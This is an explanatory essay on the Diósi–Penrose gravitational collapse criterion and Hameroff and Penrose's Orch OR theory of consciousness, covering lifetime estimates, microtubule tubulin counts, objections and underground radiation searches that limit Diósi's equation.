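E_G = (G/2) ∬ [μ₁(x) − μ₂(x)] [μ₁(y) − μ₂(y)] / |x − y| d³x d³y

The double integral runs over every pair of points x and y. It is zero if the two mass distributions are identical and positive otherwise. *On the Curiously Retro-causal Effects of Quantum State Reduction in Quantum Reality* (Penrose, 2026) describes a simpler meaning of E_G when the alternatives are two positions of one rigid body. If two copies of the body start in exactly the same place, E_G is the energy needed to move one of them to the other position when gravity is the only force between them.

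On average, the superposition then lasts for about

τ = ħ/E_G

This last step is an analogy with radioactivity. The energy of an unstable nucleus is slightly uncertain, and the greater the uncertainty, the sooner the nucleus tends to decay. Howl and colleagues treat E_G as the same kind of uncertainty. They also assume that a superposition, like a nucleus, is no more or less likely to collapse in the next moment because of how long it has already lasted, so its chance of surviving for a time t is e^(−t/τ).

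For a uniform ball of mass M and radius R, E_G approaches 6GM²/(5R) as the ball's two positions move far apart, and it reaches seven-twelfths of that value when they just touch. At larger separations, the lifetime depends mostly on the ball's mass and radius. Penrose (1992) used water droplets as examples in *Gravity and quantum mechanics*. By the formula for a ball, a droplet with a radius of 0.1 micrometres would last about two hours in two well-separated places. A droplet of 1 micrometre would last less than a tenth of a second, and one of 10 micrometres less than a microsecond. Penrose's rough figures were about ten times longer.

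The same lecture shows how much the formula depended on Penrose's judgement. He first tried the gravitational energy between the two positions of a lump, Gm²/d for a distance d. But that would make wide superpositions last longer than narrow ones, the reverse of what he expected, so about ten weeks later he switched to the energy needed to pull the two positions apart.

Gao's more basic objection, in *Does gravity induce wavefunction collapse?* (2013), is that E_G cannot measure how ill-defined time is, because it is not zero even in a strictly Newtonian world, where time is perfectly well defined. Howl and colleagues reply in effect that they use Newton's law only as an approximation for light, slow objects, while the reasoning rests on Einstein's principle. That is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but E_G is still a plausible measure of the conflict that Penrose chose, not one that general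 relativity requires.

Published versions of the criterion also differ by a numerical factor. Howl and colleagues leave the factor open in their derivation, then pick the value that gives G/2. Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, use an energy 8π times larger, which makes every lifetime about 25 times shorter. According to *Towards a theory of wavefunction collapse Part 1* (2017), Diósi's original energy was twice the one later authors derived from his approach. Quandt-Wiese (2025), in *Decoherence-free measurement of wavefunction collapse with interferometers in quantum superpositions*, calls the criterion a rule of thumb, which seems right.

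### One carbon nucleus

Hameroff and Penrose apply the criterion to carbon nuclei, for which they take a radius of a = 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ m. If a nucleus is in two positions about that far apart, they estimate E_G as roughly Gm²/a. The mass m is 2.0 × 10⁻²⁶ kg, so

- E_G ≈ (6.7 × 10⁻¹¹) × (2.0 × 10⁻²⁶)² / (2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵) ≈ 10⁻⁴⁷ J
- τ ≈ (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴) / 10⁻⁴⁷ ≈ 10¹³ s, or roughly 300,000 years.

The estimate is rough because it uses 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ m for both the radius and the displacement. The exact formula for a uniform ball gives a third of the energy and therefore a lifetime of about a million years.

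That is too slow for a brain. Hameroff and Penrose consider conscious moments of 25 milliseconds, to match the brain's 40-hertz rhythm, and these require an E_G of about 4 × 10⁻³³ J. The nuclei in a molecule are far apart compared with such small displacements, so their energies add up. Reaching the required E_G would therefore take about 4 × 10¹⁴ carbon nuclei in the same superposition, as many as in a diamond 13 micrometres across. Hameroff and Penrose put the requirement at about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins.

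An energy of 4 × 10⁻³³ J is also about a trillion times smaller than the typical thermal energy of one molecule at body temperature. Hameroff and Penrose answer that E_G does not have to compete with thermal or chemical energies, because it is an uncertainty that determines when the collapse happens and does not push anything. This answer is consistent with the criterion, but it does not explain what would protect the superposition from its surroundings before the collapse.

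### Why the mass needs a finite size

Gm²/a grows as the ball shrinks. For a point mass it is infinite, so a superposition of two positions would collapse instantly. Using the criterion therefore requires smearing each particle's mass over some distance, the cutoff length R0. A larger R0 makes E_G smaller and the lifetime longer.

Penrose and Diósi choose this length differently. Howl and colleagues note that a particle confined to a point would spread out at once, so it shouldn't be described as a point. Penrose would use the size of the region the particle's wavefunction settles into when the Schrödinger equation includes the particle's own gravity. For a solid, Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues interpret this as the distance over which each nucleus is spread around its place in the crystal (*Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, 2026). In germanium at the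 temperature of liquid nitrogen, that is about 5 × 10⁻¹² m. The properties of the material fix this value, so it can't be adjusted.

Diósi treats R0 as a new constant. He first set it to the size of a proton or neutron, about 10⁻¹⁵ m. Ghirardi, Grassi and Rimini then found that matter would gain energy much too fast at that value, and they concluded that R0 had to be about 10⁻⁷ m, as Diósi recounts in *Notes on Certain Newton Gravity Mechanisms of Wave Function Localisation and Decoherence*. In *Gravity and the Collapse of the Wave Function* (2014), Bahrami, Smirne and Bassi argue that the physically natural value of R0 causes unrealistic heating, while a much larger value is arbitrary. They try to keep the natural value by adding a kind of friction that limits the heating.

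The lifetime of a superposition depends strongly on the choice of cutoff, because nuclear matter is about 10¹² times denser than ordinary matter. For a solid object in a superposition of two positions a tiny distance apart, Diósi calculates in *Gravity-related wave function collapse* (2013) that the lifetime is about 10¹² times shorter if the nuclei count separately than if the mass is averaged over the atoms.

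The carbon example is just as sensitive to how widely the nuclear mass is assumed to be spread. Hameroff and Penrose acknowledge that nuclei are considerably spread out in most materials, yet their estimate uses the bare nuclear radius. If the mass of a carbon nucleus instead fills a ball with a radius of 5 × 10⁻¹² m, the figure for cold germanium, and the displacement stays the same, E_G falls by a factor of more than 10¹⁰. The lifetime rises from 300,000 years to about 5 × 10¹⁵ years. To compensate, a brain would need far more matter in superposition or much larger displacements.

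### Diósi's equation and Penrose's estimate

A lifetime is not a law of motion. It gives no information about what the state does during a collapse, or about matter that is not in a noticeable superposition. Diósi supplied such a law. He started from a limit on how precisely anyone can measure a gravitational field and postulated that the field really does fluctuate at random by that amount. With the same numerical factor as above, the resulting equation is

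dρ/dt = −(i/ħ)[H, ρ] − (G/2ħ) ∬ [M(x), [M(y), ρ]] / |x − y| d³x d³y

Here ρ is the density matrix, a table of the probabilities of the alternatives and the strength of the interference between them. The square brackets stand for commutators, [A, B] = AB − BA. The first term is ordinary Schrödinger evolution, where H is the energy. In the second term, M(x) is the quantum version of the mass density, smeared over R0. For a body in two places, this term shrinks the interference at the rate E_G/ħ without changing the two probabilities, which reproduces the criterion.

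The equation also implies that matter slowly heats up, because the fluctuations jostle every particle all the time, whether or not it is in a noticeable superposition. With an R0 of 10⁻¹⁵ m, Donadi and colleagues calculate that a gas would warm by about 10⁻⁴ degrees per second, or roughly ten degrees a day, which clearly doesn't happen. A larger R0 weakens the effect. Jostled charges should also emit faint radiation, and searches for it have since ruled out values of R0 in Diósi's equation smaller than an atom.

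Penrose has proposed no equation of this kind, and his criterion by itself implies neither heating nor radiation. Curceanu and colleagues, who include Diósi, therefore insist on treating the two proposals separately. But Penrose cannot easily leave the dynamics unspecified. Donadi and colleagues show that if collapses happen at random, like radioactive decays, with an average lifetime of τ, then an equation equivalent to Diósi's follows. Howl, Penrose and Fuentes also assume this timing. To avoid the heating, Penrose needs a different account of what a collapse does to a body.

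### Collapse that settles the past

The account he now favours comes from special relativity. Hameroff and Penrose describe a collapse as simultaneous across the whole superposed state, but observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are simultaneous. Suppose a body is in a superposition of being on the left and on the right, and it collapses to the left. For some fast-moving observer, the alternative on the right has already disappeared while the one on the left might still disappear, which would leave no body.

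Penrose avoids this by letting the collapse settle the past as well as the future. If the body collapses to the left, it has been on the left ever since the two alternatives separated. He calls this continuous history "classical reality" and distinguishes it from "quantum reality", in which both alternatives persist until the collapse. An experimenter can measure what state a system is in only in classical reality; in quantum reality, one can only name a state and test whether the system is in it.

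Penrose argues that collapses neither kick nor heat the body, because it never jumps in the classical history. In *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?*, McQueen (2023) points out that the idea lacks exact mathematical details, but he thinks it reasonable for Penrose to hold out for better concepts because the theories with exact equations have problems with radiation and relativity. That is a good reason to keep looking, but until someone writes down a rule for the classical history, nobody can check that it avoids the heating or work out what else it would imply.

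### Where the Planck scale enters

The Planck scale sets the threshold for collapse. Hameroff and Penrose picture the superposition as two sheets of spacetime that gradually separate. They measure the separation by multiplying a spatial part, given by E_G, by the time the superposition has lasted. Collapse happens when the product is about one in Planck units. Since the Planck energy times the Planck time equals ħ, this is the same condition as E_G × τ ≈ ħ. For the carbon nucleus in the example, E_G is about 5 × 10⁻⁵⁷ of the Planck energy, and τ is about 2 × 10⁵⁶ Planck times.

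Only the difference between the two curvatures is this minute, since the nucleus and its displacement are both about 10²⁰ times the Planck length. Howl and colleagues explain why such a small effect could still be within reach of experiments. The Planck length depends on ħ multiplied by G, both of which are tiny, whereas the lifetime depends on ħ divided by G, as the Planck mass does. With m_P for the Planck mass, one can rewrite the estimate for a compact object as

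τ ≈ (a/c) × (m_P/m)²

where a/c is roughly the time that light takes to cross the object. An object with the Planck mass would collapse in about that time. A carbon nucleus is 10¹⁸ times lighter, so it takes 10³⁶ times longer than light takes to cross it.

The criterion does not require space to have any fine structure at the Planck length. Hameroff and Penrose add that primitive elements of experience belong to the geometry of spacetime at that scale, but the formula for the lifetime does not depend on this claim.

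### Random outcomes, and collapse without gravity

The criterion gives only an average lifetime and does not determine which alternative results. Orch OR needs this choice to be non-computable, which is therefore a further hypothesis, and it has no equation. A non-computable rule might fix each outcome and still produce the usual frequencies over many trials, in which case the outcomes would look random.

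Collapse could be deterministic and still be computable. In *Spontaneous wave function collapse from non-local gravitational self-energy*, Jusufi, Singleton and Lobo (2025) modify gravity with a minimal length taken from string theory, which removes the infinite energy of point masses. Their equation is deterministic, and they derive a collapse time inversely proportional to the mass, rather than to its square. A computer could solve this kind of equation to a good approximation, so it leaves no obvious place for a non-computable choice.

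Other theories of objective reduction don't involve gravity. In 1986 Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber proposed that every particle has a tiny chance each second of spontaneously becoming localised. This rarely affects a single atom, but a large object contains so many particles that its superpositions end almost at once. A later theory, continuous spontaneous localisation (CSL), replaces the sudden events with continuous random noise. As McQueen explains, these theories need two new constants, one for the rate of collapse and one for how sharply it localises a particle. According to *Gravitational Decoherence* (2017), Diósi's equation has the same structure as CSL's. But Newton's constant sets the rate in Diósi's equation, so only R0 is left to determine.

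That economy is an attraction of invoking gravity. Because of the similarity, physicists could also observe a spontaneous collapse without learning whether gravity had caused it. To find out, they would have to measure how the lifetime varies with an object's mass, shape and displacement. Howl and colleagues calculate, for example, that a very flat disc shifted slightly along its short axis has three times the E_G of a ball with the same mass and volume, and they suggest using such differences to distinguish gravitational collapse from the alternatives.

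## How microtubules would store, compute and affect neurons

The Diósi–Penrose criterion applies to any matter in a superposition, so a theory of consciousness also needs a structure in the brain where large superpositions can form, carry information and, when they collapse, change what neurons do. Hameroff proposes the microtubule. The case for it mixes established cell biology with conjecture at almost every step.

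### The microtubule as a computer

The basic biology of microtubules is uncontroversial. The wall of a microtubule consists of tubulins stacked in columns, usually 13 side by side. Each tubulin has two slightly different halves, alpha and beta, and touches six neighbours. In most cells microtubules keep growing and falling apart. Neurons don't divide, so their microtubules can last much longer. Microtubule-associated proteins, or MAPs, link the tubes into a network. Motor proteins carry supplies along the tubes to distant synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another.

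In models from the 1980s, Hameroff and several colleagues went further and treated the wall as a cellular automaton, a grid of simple units that all update at the same time according to the states of their neighbours. Each tubulin had two states, depending on whether a mobile electron inside it was nearer the alpha half or the beta half, and electrical forces from its six neighbours determined its next state. In simulations, patterns travelled along the tube by one tubulin per step. In *Orchestrated Objective Reduction of Quantum Coherence in Brain Microtubules*, Hameroff and Penrose (1996) assume that each step lasts between 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻⁹ seconds. That gives speeds of 8 to 800 metres per second, which they compare to the speed of nerve impulses. At ten million steps per second, their example rate in 2014, the patterns would travel at only 8 centimetres per second. The simulations show that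 a grid with such rules could process information, but not that real tubulins follow the rules.

This model was entirely classical. Hameroff (2014), in *Consciousness, Microtubules, & 'Orch OR'*, recalls that he had no answer when someone asked how this computation would produce feelings. He later found an answer in Penrose's idea of a quantum computation that ends in gravitational collapse.

### One conscious moment

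Hameroff and Penrose locate consciousness in a neuron's dendrites and cell body, where it combines its inputs, rather than in the axon, the fibre that carries its impulses away. One reason is that anaesthetics remove consciousness while hardly affecting the axon's ability to fire. Another is that microtubules in dendrites are short, point in both directions and form networks, while those in axons are long and all point the same way. A conscious moment would have six steps:

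| Step | What biologists know | What the theory adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Synapses set the tubulins | Signals at a synapse let in calcium and alter proteins that bind to microtubules | The signals write information into individual tubulins |
| 2. Tubulins enter superposition | Tubulin contains rings of atoms with mobile electrons | Many tubulins are in two states at once and compute together, isolated from their surroundings |
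| 3. Entanglement spreads | Gap junctions, tiny channels between cells, link some neurons electrically | One quantum state extends along the tubes and through the channels into other neurons |
| 4. E_G reaches the threshold | Brain rhythms near 40 hertz often accompany conscious perception | The superposition grows until gravity ends it, about every 25 milliseconds |
| 5. Collapse selects states | Nothing comparable | A non-computable choice leaves one pattern of tubulin states, and a conscious moment occurs |
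| 6. The neuron responds | Microtubules guide transport and help to shape synapses | The selected pattern influences whether the neuron fires |

Hameroff and Penrose suggest that CaMKII, an enzyme that calcium activates at synapses, could write information into microtubules. The enzyme is hexagonal, with six leg-like parts on each side, and in a computer model the legs fit the spacing of the tubulins. One enzyme could therefore write six bits by attaching phosphate groups to as many as six tubulins. Even if it does, these marks are ordinary chemistry, and a cell could use them to direct its transport without any quantum computation.

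The word "orchestrated" refers mainly to the MAPs, which are supposed to tune the quantum state as frets tune a guitar string. But anything that touches the microtubule can also cause decoherence, so in 1996 Hameroff and Penrose presumed that MAPs attach only at nodes, points that take no part in the quantum oscillation. In neurons the attachment points look fairly random. Hameroff and Penrose answered that the oscillation might be complicated enough to have irregular nodes. That is possible, but the only reason to think the nodes exist is that the theory requires them.

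The last step, in which microtubules affect neurons, matters most for behaviour but is the least developed. Hameroff and Penrose suggest that the selected pattern affects where microtubule-associated proteins attach, how sensitive receptors are and where motor proteins deliver their cargo. A motor protein walks about a micrometre per second, so it passes roughly three tubulins in 25 milliseconds. Transport could influence learning over minutes or hours, but it is unlikely to affect a neuron's next impulse.

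As evidence for faster control, they cite recordings from the cortex of awake animals in which the voltage needed to make a neuron fire varied from one impulse to the next. They infer that an unknown factor causes this variation and propose that it is the microtubules. More ordinary causes are possible, such as the random opening of ion channels in the membrane. They also don't explain how a changed tubulin would act on those channels, which produce the impulse. Hameroff, in *Orch OR*, says that a group led by the physicist Anirban Bandyopadhyay has since shown that microtubule vibrations regulate firing. Even if they do, that influence need not involve gravitational collapse.

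Timing is also a problem for the theory. In experiments by the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet, the brain activity caused by a stimulus had to last for up to half a second for people to become conscious of it, yet they dated the experience to about 30 milliseconds after the stimulus. If a conscious moment takes half a second to form, it comes too late to guide rapid conversation or a return of serve in tennis. Hameroff and Penrose reply that entanglement may in some sense act backwards in time, so a conscious choice could influence earlier events. They concede that entanglement alone cannot send ordinary information into the past, but a collapse that affected whether a neuron had already fired would seem to send such information.

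### From protein shape to spin

A quantum bit, or qubit, is a system with two distinguishable states that can also be in a superposition of both. Hameroff and Penrose have changed their view of what those two states are in microtubules.

In Hameroff and Penrose's 1996 chapter, tubulin's two states were two shapes of the protein. The shape was linked to the position of an electron in a water-repelling pocket, and a change of shape moved each half of the protein by about 0.2 nanometres. There was some evidence for large changes of shape, because one half of the protein can tilt by 27 degrees in single columns of tubulin. Nobody knew whether this also happens in a complete tube, where neighbouring tubulins restrict movement.

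Changing a protein's shape moves thousands of nuclei, which takes energy and releases heat. McKemmish and colleagues objected that the cell could not supply enough energy to drive such changes in step across many microtubules, and that the changes would release too much heat. Hameroff and Penrose agreed and conceded that their early descriptions and illustrations had been misleading, but said the theory does not need large changes of shape.

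Hameroff and Penrose replaced the shapes with electric dipoles. Some of tubulin's amino acids contain flat rings of atoms around which electrons move freely. If the electrons in one ring shift to one side, they induce a matching shift in the next, which produces a weak attraction called a London force. They suppose that the rings line up along helical paths around the tube, and that the dipoles along each path store a bit by pointing either up or down. They estimate that when an electron shifts by one nanometre, a nearby carbon nucleus moves by a few femtometres.

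McKemmish and colleagues also objected that the electrons in a benzene ring already spread over the whole ring, so it has no two states to switch between. Hameroff and Penrose accept this for a single ring but reply that their theory always required at least two rings. That answers the objection as stated, but it doesn't establish that a long chain of rings in a warm protein has two stable collective states.

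In the same 2014 review, Hameroff and Penrose say they now favour magnetic dipoles, which come from the spin of electrons or possibly of nuclei. A spin behaves like a tiny magnet, and nuclear spins can remain isolated from their surroundings for a long time. But E_G depends on where the mass is, and flipping a spin barely moves it. They admit that the effect of spin on the position of nuclei is "less clear". Unless the spins move enough matter, gravity would not collapse their superposition quickly enough to be useful. Successive changes to the proposal have reduced the problems of heat and isolation by moving less and less mass, but the collapse depends on mass moving. Hameroff's later account returns to electric dipoles, which oscillate among 86 rings in each tubulin.

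### Counting the tubulins

Hameroff traces the count to a trip to the Grand Canyon after a conference in 1994. He and Penrose discussed how to set τ to a physiological time and work out how many tubulins would produce the required E_G. Penrose gave him equations for three ways of treating the protein's mass, and their 1996 chapter gives the results for a lifetime of 500 milliseconds:

- as smooth spheres: 6 × 10¹³ tubulins
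- as separate protons and neutrons: 5 × 10⁹ tubulins
- as atomic nuclei: 10⁹ tubulins

They adopted the last figure because the treatment that gives the most energy per tubulin determines how soon the state collapses.

A tubulin has about 110,000 times the mass of a proton, or about as much as 9,200 carbon nuclei. At about 10⁻⁴⁷ J for each displaced nucleus, one tubulin contributes about 10⁻⁴³ J. A lifetime of 25 milliseconds requires 4 × 10⁻³³ J, or about 4 × 10¹⁰ tubulins, and 500 milliseconds requires about 2 × 10⁹. Hameroff and Penrose's figures, 2 × 10¹⁰ and 10⁹, are half as large because they rounded up the energy per nucleus, but a factor of two matters little in such a rough estimate.

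If each neuron contains 10⁹ tubulins, 20 neurons contain 2 × 10¹⁰. If only 0.1% of each neuron's tubulins take part, reaching that total requires 20,000 neurons. Hameroff welcomed this figure because other researchers had estimated that tens of thousands of neurons take part in a conscious state.

That agreement is weak evidence. The 0.1% comes from Penrose's remark that only about this fraction of a superconductor's components are in the quantum state, and there is no reason to expect the same fraction in microtubules. The estimate of tubulins per neuron has also changed. In 1996 Hameroff and Penrose cited a measurement of about 10⁷, which under the same assumptions would give two million neurons. If all the tubulins in a single cell with 10⁹ of them took part, that cell could reach the threshold by itself in half a second. The amount of matter therefore doesn't single out brains, and the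 theory has to rely on isolation and organisation instead.

The tubulin count also stayed the same when the qubit changed from a shape to an electric dipole, although the assumed displacement fell by a factor of 80,000, from 0.2 nanometres to 2.5 femtometres. For bare nuclei, the smaller displacement makes little difference, because both distances are at least as large as the nuclear radius. But if each nucleus is spread over 5 × 10⁻¹² m, as in cold germanium, the original version needs about 3 × 10¹³ tubulins for a 25-millisecond moment, the number in about 30,000 neurons. The dipole version needs about 3 × 10²⁰, more than the roughly 9 × 10¹⁹ in a whole human brain of 86 billion neurons. Even that figure assumes that every nucleus in a tubulin moves, while the estimate based on electrons applies only to nuclei near the shifted charge.

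### The beat-frequency version

Twenty-five milliseconds is a long time to keep a quantum state isolated in warm tissue, so in 2014 Hameroff and Penrose proposed a way to shorten it. Their other motive was that it is hard to see how collapses at random times could produce a steady rhythm of 40 hertz.

The proposal resembles the slow throbbing, or beats, of two musical notes that are slightly out of tune. A quantum state with a definite energy E oscillates at the frequency E/h, where h is 2πħ. For two states with slightly different energies E₁ and E₂, let a = −E₁t/ħ and b = −E₂t/ħ. Then

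e^(ia) + e^(ib) = 2 e^(i(a+b)/2) cos((a − b)/2)

The exponential on the right oscillates quickly at the average frequency, and the cosine slowly varies its amplitude. The probability of finding the system in one of two positions then rises and falls at the beat frequency, |E₁ − E₂|/h. With frequencies of 10.000000 and 10.000040 megahertz, for example, the beat frequency is 40 hertz.

So far this is standard quantum mechanics. Hameroff and Penrose add the assumption that gravity makes the system oscillate classically between the two positions, at the beat frequency, instead of leaving it in one of them. The collapse could then take as little as 10⁻⁸ seconds while the brain rhythm stayed at 40 hertz.

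A faster collapse needs more energy and therefore more tubulins. Starting from Hameroff and Penrose's figure for 25 milliseconds, the requirements are:

| Lifetime | Tubulins needed | Neurons, if all their tubulins take part | Neurons, if 0.1% take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 milliseconds | 10⁹ | 1 | 1,000 |
| 25 milliseconds | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 20 | 20,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ seconds | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 500,000 | 500 million |
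| 10⁻⁸ seconds | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 50 million | 50 billion |

Fifty billion neurons is more than half the brain. Hameroff and Penrose instead give a figure of 10⁹ neurons, about 1% of the brain. About 5% of the tubulins in each neuron would then have to take part, fifty times the fraction they assumed before. Elsewhere in the review they say 10¹⁸ tubulins are needed, which is every tubulin in those neurons, and that many would collapse twenty times too soon. They also mention that E_G grows with the square of the mass, which would reduce the number needed. That holds for matter that moves as a single lump, whereas for separate nuclei that each move by about their own width, E_G is just the sum of the individual energies, as Hameroff and Penrose assume in their own count.

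The chosen lifetime also conflicts with their own condition that τ be much longer than one cycle of the fast oscillation. They give the period of a 10-megahertz oscillation as about 10⁻⁸ seconds, but it is 10⁻⁷, ten times longer than the proposed τ. A lifetime of 10⁻⁶ seconds would meet the condition and need a hundredth as many tubulins, but the quantum state would have to survive a hundred times longer.

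The rhythm raises difficulties too. Hameroff and Penrose assume many identical superpositions, but they also describe how tubulins differ in their genes, chemical modifications and attached molecules. In their example, E₁ and E₂ differ by only four parts in a million, so small variations could easily disrupt the common beat. They compare the result to many violinists playing the same note out of phase. But in the brain rhythm they want to explain, the activity of neurons rises and falls together, and signals with random phases would largely cancel out in a scalp recording.

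In the original version, each collapse was one conscious moment. In the current version, collapses could happen millions of times a second while conscious moments occur 40 times a second, and it is unclear which collapses would count as conscious moments. Hameroff and Penrose call the proposal tentative.

### Objections from anatomy and pharmacology

In an early critique published in 1995, the philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland disputed both the Gödel argument and the biology. One of their examples was colchicine, a gout drug that prevents microtubules from reassembling. Patients who take it stay conscious, so Grush and Churchland concluded that microtubules cannot be essential to consciousness. Penrose and Hameroff wrote a joint reply, in which Penrose covered the logic and physics and Hameroff the biology. They accused Grush and Churchland of seriously misunderstanding the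 evidence about colchicine. The drug does not reach the brain from the bloodstream, and microtubules in neurons do not go through the cycles of assembly that it blocks elsewhere. When researchers infused it directly into animals' brains, it caused severe cognitive impairment and apparent loss of consciousness.

The reply answers the objection about gout patients. But the harm caused by the infusions is poor evidence for Orch OR. A neuron that loses its microtubules also loses its internal transport, so any theory of the brain would predict harm.

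Churchland, in *Does consciousness emerge from quantum processes?*, applauds the proposal's boldness but expects more from cognitive neuroscience. She points out that awareness is one of many functions neuroscientists can't fully explain, along with how someone recalls a joke or how typing becomes automatic. This is a fair warning against treating a gap in neuroscience as a sign of new physics, though Penrose's own case for new physics rests mainly on Gödel's theorem and the measurement problem.

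Another objection concerns how tubulins are arranged in the microtubule. In the A-lattice, the alpha half of each tubulin lies beside the beta half of its neighbour in the next column. In the B-lattice, matching halves lie side by side, except along one seam. Hameroff and Penrose prefer the A-lattice because its helical paths are unbroken, and in 1998 Hameroff predicted that microtubules in cortical dendrites would mostly have it. Studies of mouse brains found mainly the B-lattice.

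They answer that some of these microtubules have several seams, which makes about a third of the structure A-type, and that A-type patches might be enough even if they are rare or temporary. They add that the theory could even work with the B-lattice, though less efficiently. But it isn't clear that patches help, because a helix that winds around the tube crosses the boundaries between all 13 columns, and only four of those boundaries are A-type in a tube with four seams. The reply also makes the original prediction very hard to refute.

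In the theory, quantum states spread from one neuron to another mainly through gap junctions. These junctions connect some neurons electrically, and there is evidence that they help synchronise 40-hertz rhythms. Carrying a quantum state would be much harder. The channel is less than 2 nanometres wide, too narrow for a microtubule or even a single tubulin to pass through. Entanglement would have to cross through the surrounding water, ions and membrane proteins, which are the kind of environment the state needs to be isolated from.

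Hameroff and Penrose list tunnelling and quantum correlations across gap junctions as untested predictions. An earlier version of their theory also predicted gap junctions between neurons and glia, the brain's supporting cells, but they acknowledge that nobody has found any. They now suggest that microtubules in different neurons might become entangled without gap junctions, and cite preliminary results from Bandyopadhyay. That would avoid the narrow-channel problem, but they do not specify what interaction would create the entanglement or confine it to the right neurons.

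## Experiments on gravitational collapse and what they leave of the theory

Nobody has yet kept a heavy enough object in two places at once for long enough to see whether gravity ends the superposition. Physicists have instead looked for a side effect of Diósi's equation, in which gravitational fluctuations constantly jostle every particle and so make charged particles emit radiation. Three searches have found no sign of this radiation. Their results severely restrict Diósi's equation, but Penrose's criterion does not by itself predict any radiation, so supporters and critics of Orch OR disagree about how much the searches matter for the theory.

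### Looking for the radiation

Donadi and colleagues calculate that a sample of N_a atoms with atomic number N should emit photons of angular frequency ω at the rate

dΓ/dω = (2/3) G e² N² N_a / (π^(3/2) ε₀ c³ R0³ ω)

where e is the charge of a proton and ε₀ is the electric constant. The factor N² appears because the protons in a nucleus sit much closer together than the wavelength of the photons, so they radiate like a single large charge. Germanium has 32 protons, which together emit about a thousand times as much as one. The electrons are too far apart to cooperate in this way at the energies in question, and the calculation leaves out their smaller contribution. The rate also depends steeply on the cutoff length R0. The more sharply the mass is concentrated, the harder the fluctuations kick it, and halving R0 multiplies the radiation by eight.

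The jostling also affects matter that is already in one place, so a search of this kind can be done without creating a superposition. But it requires extremely low background radiation. Donadi and colleagues placed an 8-centimetre-wide germanium crystal in the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, under 1,400 metres of rock that blocks all but about a millionth of the cosmic rays. Lead and copper shielded the crystal from the rock's radioactivity, and a stream of nitrogen kept out radon. They collected data for about 62 days and simulated the radiation that known impurities in the apparatus would produce.

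They counted 576 events between 1 and 3.8 million electronvolts, compared with 506 in the simulation. If R0 were 5 × 10⁻¹² m, the spread of the nuclei in the cold crystal, their formula would give about 140,000 additional events. They concluded with 95% probability that R0 is greater than 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ m.

The surplus of 70 events is about three times the random scatter expected from counting alone, though the simulation has errors of its own. The limit allows for this, since it permits up to about 114 events from collapse. Later searches make it very unlikely that collapse caused the surplus, because that would require an R0 of about 6.4 × 10⁻¹¹ m, at which the later detectors should have recorded a clear signal.

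One of these detectors was the Majorana Demonstrator, an array of germanium crystals built to look for a rare nuclear decay. In *A Search for Spontaneous Radiation from Wavefunction Collapse in the Majorana Demonstrator*, Arnquist, Avignone and colleagues (2022) analysed 37.5 kilogram-years of its data at X-ray energies. Their best fit attributed 6 events to collapse, with an uncertainty of about 400. They later corrected their limit on R0 to 2.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ m.

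The tightest limit comes from XENONnT, a dark-matter detector at Gran Sasso that contains several tonnes of liquid xenon. Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT*, searched for radiation at energies down to 1,000 electronvolts. At these low energies, the wavelength is about the width of an atom, so radiation from the negative electrons partly cancels radiation from the positive nucleus. Theirs was the first search to account for this cancellation. They found no significant excess and put R0 above 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ m at 95% confidence.

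The published limits cannot be compared directly, because physicists use two versions of Diósi's equation that differ in strength by a factor of 8π. The radiation depends on the strength divided by R0³, so changing to the weaker version, Diósi's own, divides a limit on R0 by the cube root of 8π, about 2.9.

| Search | Material and exposure | Photon energies (thousand electronvolts) | Published lower limit on R0 | Limit in Diósi's version |
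|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gran Sasso | Germanium crystal and its surroundings, 62 days | 1,000–3,800 | 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ m | 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ m |
| Majorana, corrected | Germanium, 37.5 kilogram-years | 19–100 | 2.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ m | 8.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m |
| XENONnT | Xenon, 1.16 tonne-years | 1–140 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ m | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ m |

Curceanu and colleagues convert the Majorana limit but leave the Gran Sasso limit at 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ m. This looks like an oversight, because both teams used the same formula for the emission. The conclusion still holds with the corrected Gran Sasso limit of 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ m, which is more than three times the spread of the nuclei in germanium. The XENONnT limit is about 90 times that spread.

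### What is left of Diósi's equation

Diósi's equation remains possible if R0 is large. The value of 10⁻⁷ m that Ghirardi, Grassi and Rimini recommended is about 200 times the XENONnT limit. Because the radiation falls as 1/R0³, testing that value would take a search roughly ten million times more sensitive.

If R0 is too large, collapse becomes too weak to explain why ordinary objects have definite positions. Figurato, Dirindin and colleagues (2024) looked for the upper limit in *On the effectiveness of the collapse in the Diósi-Penrose model*. They imagined a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon in two places at once, 100 micrometres apart. The sheet was 25 micrometres wide, about the smallest thing the eye can resolve. Collapse would take on the order of a second for any R0, but the eye can register changes within about a hundredth of a second. Strictly speaking, the model therefore doesn't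 guarantee that everything visible has a definite position. A sheet ten times wider would collapse quickly enough if R0 were below about 10⁻⁴ m, which they propose as a reasonable upper limit. They estimate that radiation searches would need to become 10¹⁸ times more sensitive to cover the whole range up to that limit.

The searches also assume that the fluctuations are white noise, equally strong at every frequency. If the noise were weaker at high frequencies, it could still collapse superpositions while producing hardly any X-rays. Arnquist and colleagues note that theorists often place such a cutoff at 10¹¹ to 10¹² hertz. Even the lowest-energy X-rays in the XENONnT search have frequencies above 10¹⁷ hertz.

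This loophole is real, but Curceanu and colleagues point out that anyone who proposes such noise has to specify its spectrum and check it against lower-frequency measurements of, for example, heating and tiny random forces. Buompane, Cavanna and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Physics Midterm Plan at LNGS*, describe plans for new germanium detectors at Gran Sasso to test models with this kind of noise and models in which friction limits the heating.

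### From the radiation limit to the number of tubulins

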